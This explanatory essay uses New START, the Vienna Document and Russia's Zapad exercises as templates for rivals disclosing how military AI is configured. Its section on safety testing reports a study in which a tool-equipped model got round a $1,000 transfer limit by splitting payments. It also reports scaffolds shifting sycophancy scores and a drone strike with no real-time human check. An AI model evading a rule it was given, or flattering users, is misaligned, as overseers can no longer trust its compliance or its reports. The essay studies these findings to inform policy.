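# Military information exchanges as templates for disclosing how AI systems are deployed

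## What military information exchanges are, and what an AI deployment configuration is

Military information exchanges are arrangements in which states, including rivals, tell each other selected facts about their own armed forces, such as how many tanks a brigade has, where its barracks are, and when it will leave them for a large exercise. The United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia, and nearly all of Europe ran such exchanges for decades while keeping most of their military secrets. Could two rivals tell each other, in similarly broad terms, how they have set up their military AI, and would it matter if they did?

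In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats these measures as confidence-building rather than arms control because they include no enforcement or verification and restrain neither country's AI. Neither government has agreed to give the other any data about the AI systems it has deployed.

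### The vocabulary of exchange

A confidence-building measure is a step states take to reduce each other's uncertainty about military forces or intentions, without necessarily limiting the forces. Governments never settled on a common definition during the Cold War, according to Lachowski's 2004 history for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. One often-cited definition was the "communication of credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". The list in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures* is far looser, ranging from liaison officers to joint sports events. A hotline is probably the plainest example. The one Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, took no weapons out of service.

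A tank brigade stationed near a border can illustrate the other terms. A declaration is a statement by a state about its own forces, given to another state in an agreed format. For example, it could state how many tanks the brigade has and where it is based. When both sides make declarations on a fixed schedule and in the same categories, they have a data exchange. European states have one under the Vienna Document. The first chapter of the 1999 version, reproduced by CVCE (2005), an archive of European history, sets out an annual exchange of military information. A notification is a message that a state sends when a specified event happens or is about to happen. For example, if the brigade is going to join a large exercise, the state tells its neighbours weeks ahead.

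Verification means checking a declaration against evidence that the declaring state does not fully control. For example, foreign inspectors can visit a barracks and count the tanks, or another state can photograph the tank park by satellite. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses to check what another state declares. Inspections require an agreement, but the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* notes that the United States and Russia would run such sensors with or without a treaty, because they supply basic intelligence, and that the two countries drew most of their evidence about compliance from these sensors.

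The Congressional Research Service makes two other points that are relevant to AI. First, verification is almost always a matter of judgment, because political leaders have to decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation. Second, a state can need less information to check a commitment than its intelligence service would like to have. For example, it can confirm the number of missiles without learning how well they fly. This difference makes coarse disclosure possible, in which a state declares broad categories and leaves out the details an enemy could exploit.

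### Informing and limiting

Some military agreements only provide for sharing information, while others also limit weapons. Zagorski (2024), in *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE*, calls measures that keep lines of communication open, or that provide for regular exchanges, notices and checks, "soft" arms control. "Hard" arms control caps numbers or restricts where weapons may go. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, combined both (text in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). Article II capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads and 800 launchers. Article VII created a shared database and required each side to notify the other of changes in the data. The two countries could have exchanged this information without the limits in Article II.

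Exchanging information and limiting military activity are not completely separate. In the 1986 Stockholm agreement, states agreed not to hold exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless they had forecast them two years in advance, so a state could avoid the limit by supplying information early enough.

The distinction between limiting systems and disclosing them matters for AI because a government that would refuse any cap on its systems might still agree to describe them. Such an agreement is harder to check, however. A treaty limit defines what the other side should look for, whereas a promise only to inform can be broken only by a missing or false declaration, which somebody has to be able to notice. Zagorski adds that arms control of any kind can reduce only the risk of an unintended war. It can lengthen the warning before a deliberate attack but cannot prevent one.

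The European and nuclear exchanges trace back to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops and left most other measures voluntary. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) records stricter terms: 42 days' notice, a threshold of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and inspections that the host had no right to refuse. The Vienna Document of 1990 added the annual exchange, and states revised it several times. In 1991, START combined data exchanges, notifications and inspections for long-range nuclear weapons. The Treaty on Open Skies followed in 1992 and provided for observation flights over each other's territory. New START, in 2010, adopted a simpler and cheaper version of START's checks. Little of this still works. New START, which Russia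 had suspended in 2023, expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia have both left Open Skies, and Zagorski describes the Vienna Document as not operational amid the war in Ukraine.

### One model, two configurations

An information exchange about tanks counts tanks, but it is less obvious what an exchange about AI should count. Counting models is a poor choice, because an army could give one language model two jobs, each with its own deployment configuration. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. A deployment configuration is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and human approvals as actually used.

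Summarising reports is already an ordinary job for military AI systems. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that American military staff can now chat with three companies' commercial models on a platform called GenAI.mil. The platform's version of ChatGPT supports document-heavy, unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

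The other job is to task a drone. In February the Californian company Scout AI (2026) showed its Fury model turning a commander's plain-language objective into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the vehicle drove to its waypoint and sent the drones towards an unarmed truck, and one drone detonated an explosive charge on impact. No person intervened in real time. Fury and ChatGPT are different products, but Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, said the company's approach draws on the same broad kind of model that runs civilian language systems. It is therefore plausible that one model could do both jobs.

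Set side by side, the two might look like this:

| | Summarising reports | Tasking a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the same | the same |
| Instructions | condense these reports to a page | find and follow vehicles in this area |
| Tools | reads uploaded files | reads sensor feeds, sends commands to drones |
| Permissions | cannot send anything out | may launch and redirect drones inside a set zone |
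| Human approvals | an officer reads every summary | an operator approves the mission at the start |
| A typical mistake | a wrong sentence in a briefing | a drone over the wrong village, or the wrong border |

Many real systems fall between these columns. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. An agent here is a model inside software that lets it take actions and respond to the results. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported lasting concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

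A purchase contract also doesn't settle which job a model gets. Vincent reports that the Pentagon demanded the right to use any commercial AI it bought for any purpose its leaders consider lawful. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. A rival that obtained a complete list of the Pentagon's models would still know little about how the Pentagon uses them.

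### What a safety test of the model leaves out

Developers commonly test a model by itself, asking it questions and scoring the answers. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, distinguishes this from agent safety, which concerns the model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. The harness is the control software around the model, and the same model can run in several harnesses.

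*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tests how much a model's set-up changes its behaviour. In a simulated bank, two open models were told not to transfer more than $1,000 or split payments to get round the limit. They then received identical requests under two conditions, one in which they could only reply in text and one in which they had a tool that moved the money. Llama 3.1 never broke the rule in the text-only condition. With the tool, it made or attempted forbidden transfers in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, a model asked to move $2,000 refused when it could only reply in text, but sent two payments of $1,000 when it had the tool.

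The result is striking but should be treated with caution. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the study covered only one task. The other model, Mistral 7B, already gave rule-breaking advice in 18% of the text-only cases in two of the categories. A model without a tool also cannot attempt a transfer, so part of the jump may come from measuring different things in the two conditions.

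Results for newer models are less dramatic. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models from February 2026. The models received questions either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are wrappers that, for instance, make a model reason in steps or share a question among several copies. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which broke each question into pieces, lowered it by 7.3 points, but here too some of the change is probably due to measurement, because the scaffold often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The choice of benchmark explained about 33 times as much of the variation as the choice of scaffold.

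Configuration had little effect on average scores, but individual models moved in opposite directions. On the same set of questions about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the question-splitting scaffold cut the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The four benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals, which all concern what a model writes, so the small average effects offer little reassurance about an agent that can fly an aircraft.

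Two other studies support this. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on 128 simulated workflows, and the safety ranking of the models changed substantially from one harness to another. Even a modest claim such as "this model is safer than that one" may therefore not hold when the software around the models changes. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), which covers small firms that adopt AI agents, the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision that the firm had probably not made consciously.

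These experiments support the claim that nobody can predict how a drone-tasking agent will behave from the test scores of the model inside it alone. None of them involved a military system, and they do not show that tools always make a model less safe. But a government that tells its rival "our model passed its safety tests" has said little about the drone unless the rival also knows the configuration. This is the reason for wanting disclosure, and it suggests that declarations should count configurations.

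### Three fields and two tests

A complete description of a configuration would be a gift to an enemy, who could use the exact instructions, the data sources and the number of seconds an operator has to object. A coarse declaration might have just three fields:

- Autonomy level: how much the system may decide and do without a person acting.
- Human-control arrangement: who can approve, watch or stop the system, at what moment and with what information.
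- Tool category: the broad class of things the system can act on, such as databases, sensors, networks or weapons.

For the summariser, the entries would be something like "low", "an officer reviews all output" and "databases". For the drone agent, they would be something like "high", "one approval before launch" and "sensors and weapons". A declaration that gave only the model's name would not distinguish these two uses. Others, including Miotto in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, have looked to the older exchanges for such measures.

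Any such field has to pass two tests. First, it must be safe to disclose, meaning the answer would not help an enemy attack, evade or deceive the system. States have rejected transparency on this ground before. In 1955, the Soviet Union denounced President Eisenhower's proposal for mutual reconnaissance flights as an attempt to legitimise espionage.

The other test is whether a field is informative, meaning that its entry gives the rival reason to believe something it did not believe before. Lachowski's history includes an example that failed this test. In the autumn of 1981, with Poland in crisis, Moscow gave notice of a manoeuvre that apparently involved about 100,000 troops. The notice omitted the exercise's name and the number of soldiers, and gave its location only as a zone roughly as large as Poland. An entry can also fail by being cheap talk, a statement that the sender can make without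 giving anything up and that nobody can check.

The tests can conflict, because information good enough to reassure a rival may also help it attack. The announcement of Agent Network shows how this transparency–security trade-off might look for AI. According to the Department of War, the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This is in effect a rough public declaration of a configuration, although no treaty required it and no rival reciprocated. It was presumably safe to disclose, since the department chose to publish it. Its value to a reader in Beijing is harder to judge. That reader learns that a person is involved somewhere between the agents and the strike, but not how long the person has to decide or what appears on the screen, and satellites cannot verify that the person is there.

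## What New START disclosed and what it kept back

The declarations that Washington and Moscow exchanged under New START were much more detailed than an entry such as "one approval before launch". The treaty covered long-range missiles on land and in submarines, their launchers, and heavy bombers. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Both countries met its limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). In 2021 they extended it for five more years, as the text allowed.

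### What each side sent, and when

Article VII, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces with the rest of the treaty, leaves the contents of the shared database to a protocol. Part Two of the protocol lists the categories of data, and Part Four sets most of the deadlines. The U.S. government went through both, clause by clause, in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. The schedule looked roughly like this:

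| Deadline | What each side sent |
|---|---|
| 45 days after signature | Diagrams of the sites that inspectors might visit |
| 45 days after entry into force | The first full set of data, with photographs of weapon types that the other side did not already have |
| Every six months | A complete update, no later than 30 days after the period ended |
| Five days after a change | A notification giving the new data |
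| 48 hours before the event | Notice that a solid-fuelled missile was about to leave its factory |
| Once a year, by agreement | Flight data from up to five missile launches |

The full set of data gave the number of missiles, launchers and warheads at each base, the dimensions of each type of missile, and the features that distinguish one variant of a bomber from another. It also listed, by name and coordinates, the sites that were open to inspection and those that were not. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a number that its owner applied to it and never reused. The 1991 START treaty (START I) had required such numbers only on missiles for mobile launchers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*.

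A single Russian missile shows how the messages fitted together. At least 48 hours before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, Russia had to tell the United States its type, its identifier and the factory's location, giving the United States time to observe it by satellite. Russia then had up to 30 days to move it to another declared site. When a crew loaded the missile into a launcher, both became "deployed", and Russia had five days to report this. If the crew took the missile out for maintenance, both became "non-deployed" and Russia had to report again. Russia also had to report a test launch, which removed the missile from the count. Each message had to include the type, place, date and identifier so that the Americans could correct their copy of the database.

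As an exception, each side reported warhead numbers only in the six-monthly updates, so a crew could add or remove warheads without its side having to notify the other.

Each year the two countries could exchange recordings of telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts in flight, from an equal number of launches, up to five. The receiving side also got the information needed to interpret each recording, could ask for playback equipment, and could complain within 180 days if the quality was poor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) explains that telemetry mattered less than it had under START I, which counted each type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads it had carried in tests. Telemetry helped to establish that number. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, so neither country needed telemetry to check the limits,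 but they kept the exchange as a confidence-building measure.

The negotiators also allowed for weapons that did not fit the categories. If one side thought a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, it could raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint committee that was supposed to meet at least twice a year. The commission could add categories of data, as long as this didn't affect either side's substantive rights or obligations. But the country with the new weapon did not have to delay deployment during the dispute. Military AI changes much faster than missiles do, so an AI exchange would probably depend more on such a committee.

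### Devices that made disclosure safe

Several rules that look like technicalities let the two governments be this open without revealing what they wanted to protect. The most useful for AI is the definition of "warhead". According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, a warhead under New START is "a unit of account, not a physical item", meaning that a declaration counts whatever the parties have agreed to define as a warhead.

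Under New START, each re-entry vehicle on a missile counted as one warhead, even if it held a conventional explosive. A re-entry vehicle is the part of a missile that carries a weapon back through the atmosphere to its target. Each deployed bomber also counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. A country with 50 missiles carrying four re-entry vehicles each, plus ten bombers, would therefore declare 210 warheads.

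The bomber rule was a compromise. Neither country routinely kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers, so a literal count would have been zero, even though the weapons were stored at or near the air bases. The negotiators settled on counting one weapon per bomber, partly because bombers are too slow to be useful in a surprise first strike.

Under this definition, neither side had to discuss what was inside a re-entry vehicle. Inspectors only had to count objects, and the host could cover each one to hide its shape. Some missiles carry decoys or ballast, which did not count towards the limit. Inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that these were not nuclear, without learning anything about the design of the real warheads.

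A declared total means little to anyone who does not know the counting rule. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, in July 2009 the United States declared more than 5,900 deployed warheads under START I, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200 under the 2002 Moscow Treaty. START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, even if some carried fewer, and the Moscow Treaty let each country count in its own way. If two armies declared how many AI configurations they had without first agreeing on what counts as one, their totals could differ just as widely for no military reason.

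The other devices were smaller:

- Each side gave the coordinates of its missile silos only to the nearest minute. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so a declared position could be some 900 metres too far north or south. This was too rough for aiming at a hardened silo. It probably protected little in practice, because satellites can photograph silos, but it spared both governments from handing over a target list.
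- Each side listed a submarine under its home base even while it was in a shipyard for an overhaul. Inspectors could visit bases, and the two governments wanted to keep them out of shipyards, where they could not adequately protect sensitive equipment. Both accepted this because satellites can generally keep track of submarines in any case.
- The database had two marks for gaps. Three dashes meant that a side did not have the item, or that the category did not apply to it. Three asterisks meant that the information existed and the side would supply it when it became available. A blank could have meant either of these, or a refusal. With the marks, a side that left out a figure still had to make a claim, and the claim could turn out to be false.

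The last of these would be easy to copy. An empty "tool category" field in an AI declaration would be hard to interpret, because it could mean "no tools" or "not yet decided". If the government had to write one or the other, a rival could hold it to that answer.

### What neither side declared

The protocol had no category for targets, submarine patrol areas or warhead design. It also left out warheads in storage and all short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. The exclusion of short-range weapons was one of Washington's grievances against the treaty. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, called the Russian advantage an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States.

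The treaty's rules on movement kept the current position of a weapon vague. The database listed a submarine under its home base, whether it was there or at sea. A bomber's owner had to report its visits to other places only if they lasted more than 24 hours, and for visits abroad named a region rather than an airfield. Mobile missiles could leave their bases for field exercises without restriction. The negotiators allowed this because a missile that is hard to find is more likely to survive an attack, which they regarded as stabilising.

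I think such detailed disclosure was tolerable because the survival of each arsenal depended on submarines that were hard to find and missiles that could move. A rival that knew how many there were and where they were based still could not find them. New START therefore protected secrets mostly by leaving out whole subjects, and it was precise on the subjects it included, down to the number on an individual missile. Coarse disclosure instead covers a sensitive subject in vague terms.

 

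### How the data and the checks supported one another

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to missile, submarine and bomber bases. The other eight, "Type Two", went to places such as storage sites, test ranges and loading facilities at factories, and to sites the owner had declared closed.

For a Type One inspection of a missile base, the visiting country gave at least 32 hours' notice before its team arrived in the host country. At the base, the host declared how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the host had to let them see how many it actually carried. The host therefore had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose.

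If one missile in ten secretly carried an extra re-entry vehicle and inspectors chose missiles at random, ten inspections would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one of them. If only one missile in fifty carried an extra, the chance would drop to about 18%. The inspections were therefore fairly good at exposing large-scale cheating within a year or two, but unlikely to catch a handful of extra warheads. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, which covers 2024, adds that the risk of discovery could also deter false declarations.

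New START allowed fewer inspections than the 28 a year under START I. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that this did not make the treaty weaker, because one Type One inspection covered what had taken two under START I and the number of sites to inspect had fallen from about 70 to 35.

When a country introduced a new type of missile, or converted a launcher or bomber to another use for the first time, it had to exhibit the result to the other side, which could measure it and compare it with the database. Inspectors could later use what the exhibition had shown to confirm that an object was the type its owner said it was.

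Each country watched the other by satellite during the long intervals between visits. Article X prohibited them from interfering with each other's satellites and from concealing weapons in ways that impeded verification. The ban on concealment did not apply to shelters or to existing cover practices at missile bases. Some rules also required a country to display evidence. For example, if it burned the fuel out of a solid-fuelled missile, it generally had to cut or pierce the empty casing and leave it in the open for 60 days.

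New START's declarations, inspections and satellite monitoring would each have lost much of their value without the others. Without the declarations, inspectors would have had no numbers to check. Satellites could not count the re-entry vehicles under a missile's nose cone, so without inspections each side would have had to take the other's word for its warhead totals.

By 1 February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections, sent each other 25,449 notifications and completed 42 of the six-monthly data exchanges. The notifications averaged nearly six a day over twelve years. The number of inspections was equal to almost exactly nine years of the full quota, which was 36 a year, 18 for each side.

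The two countries had halted inspections by April 2020 because of the pandemic, so all 328 took place before then. Notifications continued, and the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* concluded that these and satellites had provided adequate verification in the meantime. That was reasonable after a year without inspections, because both countries could still compare new data with nine years of inspection results.

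### Suspension and expiry

Inspections never resumed. The United States found that Russia had failed since 2022 to admit American inspectors, and on 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. His conditions for returning were unrelated to how well the exchange was working. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that the United States would have to end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks.

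Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and retaliated in steps. It withheld its own six-monthly update in March and most notifications from 1 June, and it suspended inspections and telemetry, according to NTI. It kept sending simpler notices of missile launches and major exercises because separate agreements from 1988 and 1989 required them.

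Russia said it would still respect the limits, but the *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* shows that Washington could do little to confirm this. The State Department had high confidence that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024. However, it could not certify compliance because it thought Russia was probably close to 1,550 warheads for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded that number at times. It conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

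In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the central limits informally for another year. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Liang reports, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did. Putin's offer did not include the exchange of data. Had Washington accepted, the two countries would have had limits without the information they used to check them, the reverse of an agreement only to share information.

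Nothing has replaced the exchange. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks. The statement also gave no time frame, and Putin acknowledged that it was not binding, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of December, Washington was not negotiating a successor to New START with Russia or China, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

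The format would be easy to revive if governments wanted to. *A New START Model for Transparency in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, contains sample declarations on the New START pattern for all five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

### Who saw the detail

Most of what the two governments told each other never reached anyone else. Article VII set separate rules for the public:

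| Information | The other government | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Totals under the three limits | Yes | Yes |
| Other data, such as warheads at each base | Yes | Only if both agreed, or if a country published its own |
| Coordinates, identifiers and site diagrams | Yes | No, unless both agreed |
| Targets, patrol areas and warhead design | No | No |

In the first public totals, from February 2011, the United States had 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia had 1,537 on 521, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*. Outsiders could use these figures to compare the two arsenals but not to locate any of the weapons.

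The public learned more under START I than under New START. START I's detailed data became public about three months after each exchange, and a separate agreement, listed among the U.S. Department of War's START I documents, covered what the two sides could release. New START told each government more about the other than START I had, because it required them to exchange actual warhead numbers. One possible reason for giving the public less is that a government can show a rival things that it would not want every other country to see.

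In 2023, the United States withheld its March update from Russia but still published its totals: 1,419 warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The Russian column read "Not provided". Russia now had only these public totals for current American numbers, apart from what its own intelligence could collect.

Under New START, Washington and Moscow gave each other fine detail, and the public got a coarse version. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* described what the two sides received in 2012 as "a very detailed picture" of both forces. Neither ever had to judge the other's compliance from the public totals alone, which limits what the treaty can show about coarse disclosure between rivals. If Washington told Beijing only that an AI system had "high" autonomy and "one approval before launch", Beijing's position would be closer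 to the public's under New START than to Moscow's.

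## The Vienna Document's thresholds and Open Skies' limited observation

New START gave two governments a detailed view of each other's weapons. Two European agreements were designed to reveal less detail. The Vienna Document does not require states to report exercises below a certain size. The Treaty on Open Skies let states photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with cameras of limited resolution.

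### What the Vienna Document covers

The latest full version is *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, the United States and every other NATO country. It binds OSCE members politically but is not a treaty. The document applies to Europe as far east as the Urals and to Central Asia, so most of Russia's land area lies outside it.

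By 15 December each year, each state in the Vienna Document tells the others what land and air forces it will have on 1 January, down to the brigade or regiment. For the tank brigade near the border in the earlier example, the entry would give its name, the command above it, whether it is active, the location of its headquarters, its authorised peacetime strength, and how many tanks, armoured vehicles, guns and helicopters it has. States also exchange photographs and technical data for each type of major weapon. The entry leaves out ammunition, training and war plans, and the authorised strength can differ from the number of soldiers actually present.

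A second annual exchange covers defence planning: policy and doctrine, planned force size and equipment, past spending and the coming budget. This is the vaguest part of the document, and other states can ask for clarification. The document largely omits navies. An OSCE article reviewing the 2011 revision, also titled *Vienna Document 2011*, describes an exchange of information on naval forces as still only a proposal.

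The first state to deploy a new type of major weapon in the zone must demonstrate it to the others within a year. The 2011 revision let states hold the demonstration before formal deployment, so that they could combine it with other events and save money. A one-year deadline works for tanks, but an army could replace the model in an AI system several times in that period.

The remaining duties depend on events:

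| Event | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| An exercise with at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Notify all members at least 42 days ahead |
| An exercise with at least 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Invite observers from all members |
| A request to inspect an area | Accept up to three a year; inspectors may enter within 36 hours of asking and stay for 48 |
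| A request to check a unit's declared data | Accept one visit a year for every 60 units declared, up to 15 |
| A question about unusual military activity | Reply within 48 hours |

Three inspections a year is very few for a country the size of Russia. After the third, no other state can demand one until January. The inspectors check an area for large-scale military activity, which is much less exact than counting re-entry vehicles on a chosen missile. The host can also keep them out of sensitive places.

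### Staying below the line

Suppose an army wants to exercise 26,000 troops and 480 tanks. A single exercise of that size requires 42 days' notice and foreign observers. Two exercises of 13,000 troops would each still require observers, because the threshold is "at least" 13,000. Three exercises of about 8,700 troops and 160 tanks each would require neither observers nor notice. To find how many exercises an army needs to avoid giving notice, divide the number of troops by 8,999 and round up. An army of 100,000 would need 12, or 8 if it only wanted to avoid observers.

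The parts must count as separate exercises. The Vienna Document's thresholds apply to formations engaged "in the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command", so a general staff can put each part under a different headquarters. The exercise is the unit of account, in the terms used for New START, but the state holding it largely decides whether the parts are one activity or several.

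States can get round the thresholds in two other ways. The document counts the troops involved at any one time, so an army can rotate 100,000 people through an exercise without ever having 9,000 in the field together. It also makes an exception for exercises that begin without warning to the troops. The state need only notify the others when such an exercise starts, and it need not admit observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exception makes sense because armies need to test their readiness, but NATO (2017) reported that Russia's chief of the general staff counted 24 such "snap" exercises by November 2017, all comparable in size to the large annual ones. Litzenberger (2017), a senior American diplomat at NATO at the time, wrote in *Beyond Zapad 2017* that one of these, in February 2014, involved 150,000 troops and masked the occupation of Crimea.

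The thresholds date from 1992, and European armies have shrunk since then. Several governments wanted lower thresholds, and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) reported a resolution calling for the same change. With a notification threshold of 5,000, the army in the example would have to divide its 26,000 troops into six parts instead of three, which would make evasion harder but would not stop it. A rule that added together exercises close to each other in place and time would probably do more, although states would then argue about what "close" means.

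States could also evade thresholds for AI by splitting up what they deploy. Suppose they had to declare any system that directs more than 50 drones. An operator with 100 drones could run two copies of the same agent with 50 drones each and declare neither. Copying software takes almost no effort, so this would be easier than dividing an army, which takes staff officers and months of planning.

### Zapad 2017

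In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held Zapad, an exercise that takes place every four years. Belarus notified the OSCE of 12,700 troops, which Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* breaks down into 7,200 Belarusians, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 troops in Russia. The total was high enough to require notice but 300 short of the number that would have required observers.

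Few neighbours believed the declared troop total for the Zapad-2017 exercise. The Polish general staff estimated 100,000 troops, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000, according to RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017). RUSI, a British defence think tank, itself expected 65,000 to 70,000.

RUSI based part of its argument on equipment numbers that Russia itself had notified in connection with the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped heavy weapons. Russia listed 110 tanks, 200 armoured vehicles and 50 guns for the 2,500 troops on Russian soil. That much equipment belongs to roughly one tank regiment, one motorised-rifle regiment and one reconnaissance battalion, which together have about 4,700 soldiers. Replacing 2,500 with 4,700 raises the total to 14,900, above the observation threshold. A reader could tell from Russia's figures alone, without satellite images, that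 the troop and equipment numbers could not both be right.

The rest of the estimate was less reliable. The Russian defence ministry had ordered 4,162 railway carriages for traffic to Belarus, up from 50 the year before, and RUSI inferred that a whole tank division of about 9,600 soldiers was on its way. RUSI's count after the exercise, *Formations and Units involved in 'Zapad-2017' Russian-Belarussian strategic exercises*, accepted the official figure of 3,100 Russians in Belarus, which is too low to include such a division. The revised total was about 48,000. About 23,000 of them had exercised in the areas officially reserved for Zapad, which is still 10,000 above the observation threshold.

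NATO published a list of Russia's annual exercises that puts the 12,700 in context. A selection:

| Exercise | Region | Troops Russia announced | NATO's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2009 | West | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| Zapad 2013 | West | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | East | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | Centre | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | South | 12,500 | 120,000 |
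| Zapad 2017 | West | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

NATO was a party to the dispute, so its estimates deserve some suspicion, but Russia's own announced figures show the same pattern. Russia never announced as many as 13,000 troops in the west and south, where the Vienna Document applies, but it announced about 100,000 in the east and centre, which NATO treats as outside the document's reach. Litzenberger also cites a report by TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Kavkaz 2016 involved more than 120,000 people, with no more than 12,500 in the southern area at any one time. If so, Russia may have kept to the letter of the rule on simultaneous troop numbers.

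Some of the disagreement was about what to count. NATO's spokesperson argued that exercises across Russia in the same week formed a single strategic exercise. Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, objected to what NATO countries were including in their totals, according to *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games* (Nordwall, 2017). Western governments made mistakes too. A figure of 100,000 continued to circulate after the exercise, although the Carnegie Endowment found no visible evidence for it. Moscow used the high estimates to ridicule Western worries.

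Observers could have settled much of this. Without them, published figures ranged from 12,700 to 240,000, and Russia's neighbours had to prepare for numbers that were probably several times too high. Litzenberger suggests that Moscow saw some advantage in keeping the West uncertain and in choosing how to show off its new weapons. A coarse disclosure regime works badly if one side thinks its rival's uncertainty is useful.

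### The questions of February 2022

The duty to answer questions has no size threshold. If a state worries about "unusual and unscheduled" activity by another state's forces outside their peacetime locations, it can ask for an explanation and should receive one within 48 hours. If unsatisfied, it can call a meeting with the other state, and then a meeting of all members. The activity must be "militarily significant", and in 2022 Russia used this condition to refuse a request.

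On 11 February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia to explain the forces gathering near Ukraine's border. According to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*, it asked for their purpose, exact location, units, numbers and equipment, and when their activity would end. Two days later Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba said no answer had arrived. Russia says it replied on 14 February. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* quotes the Russian foreign ministry's spokesperson, Maria Zakharova, as saying that Russia was conducting no significant activity that required notice and would not attend any meetings. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne reported that Ukraine rejected the reply as late and empty.

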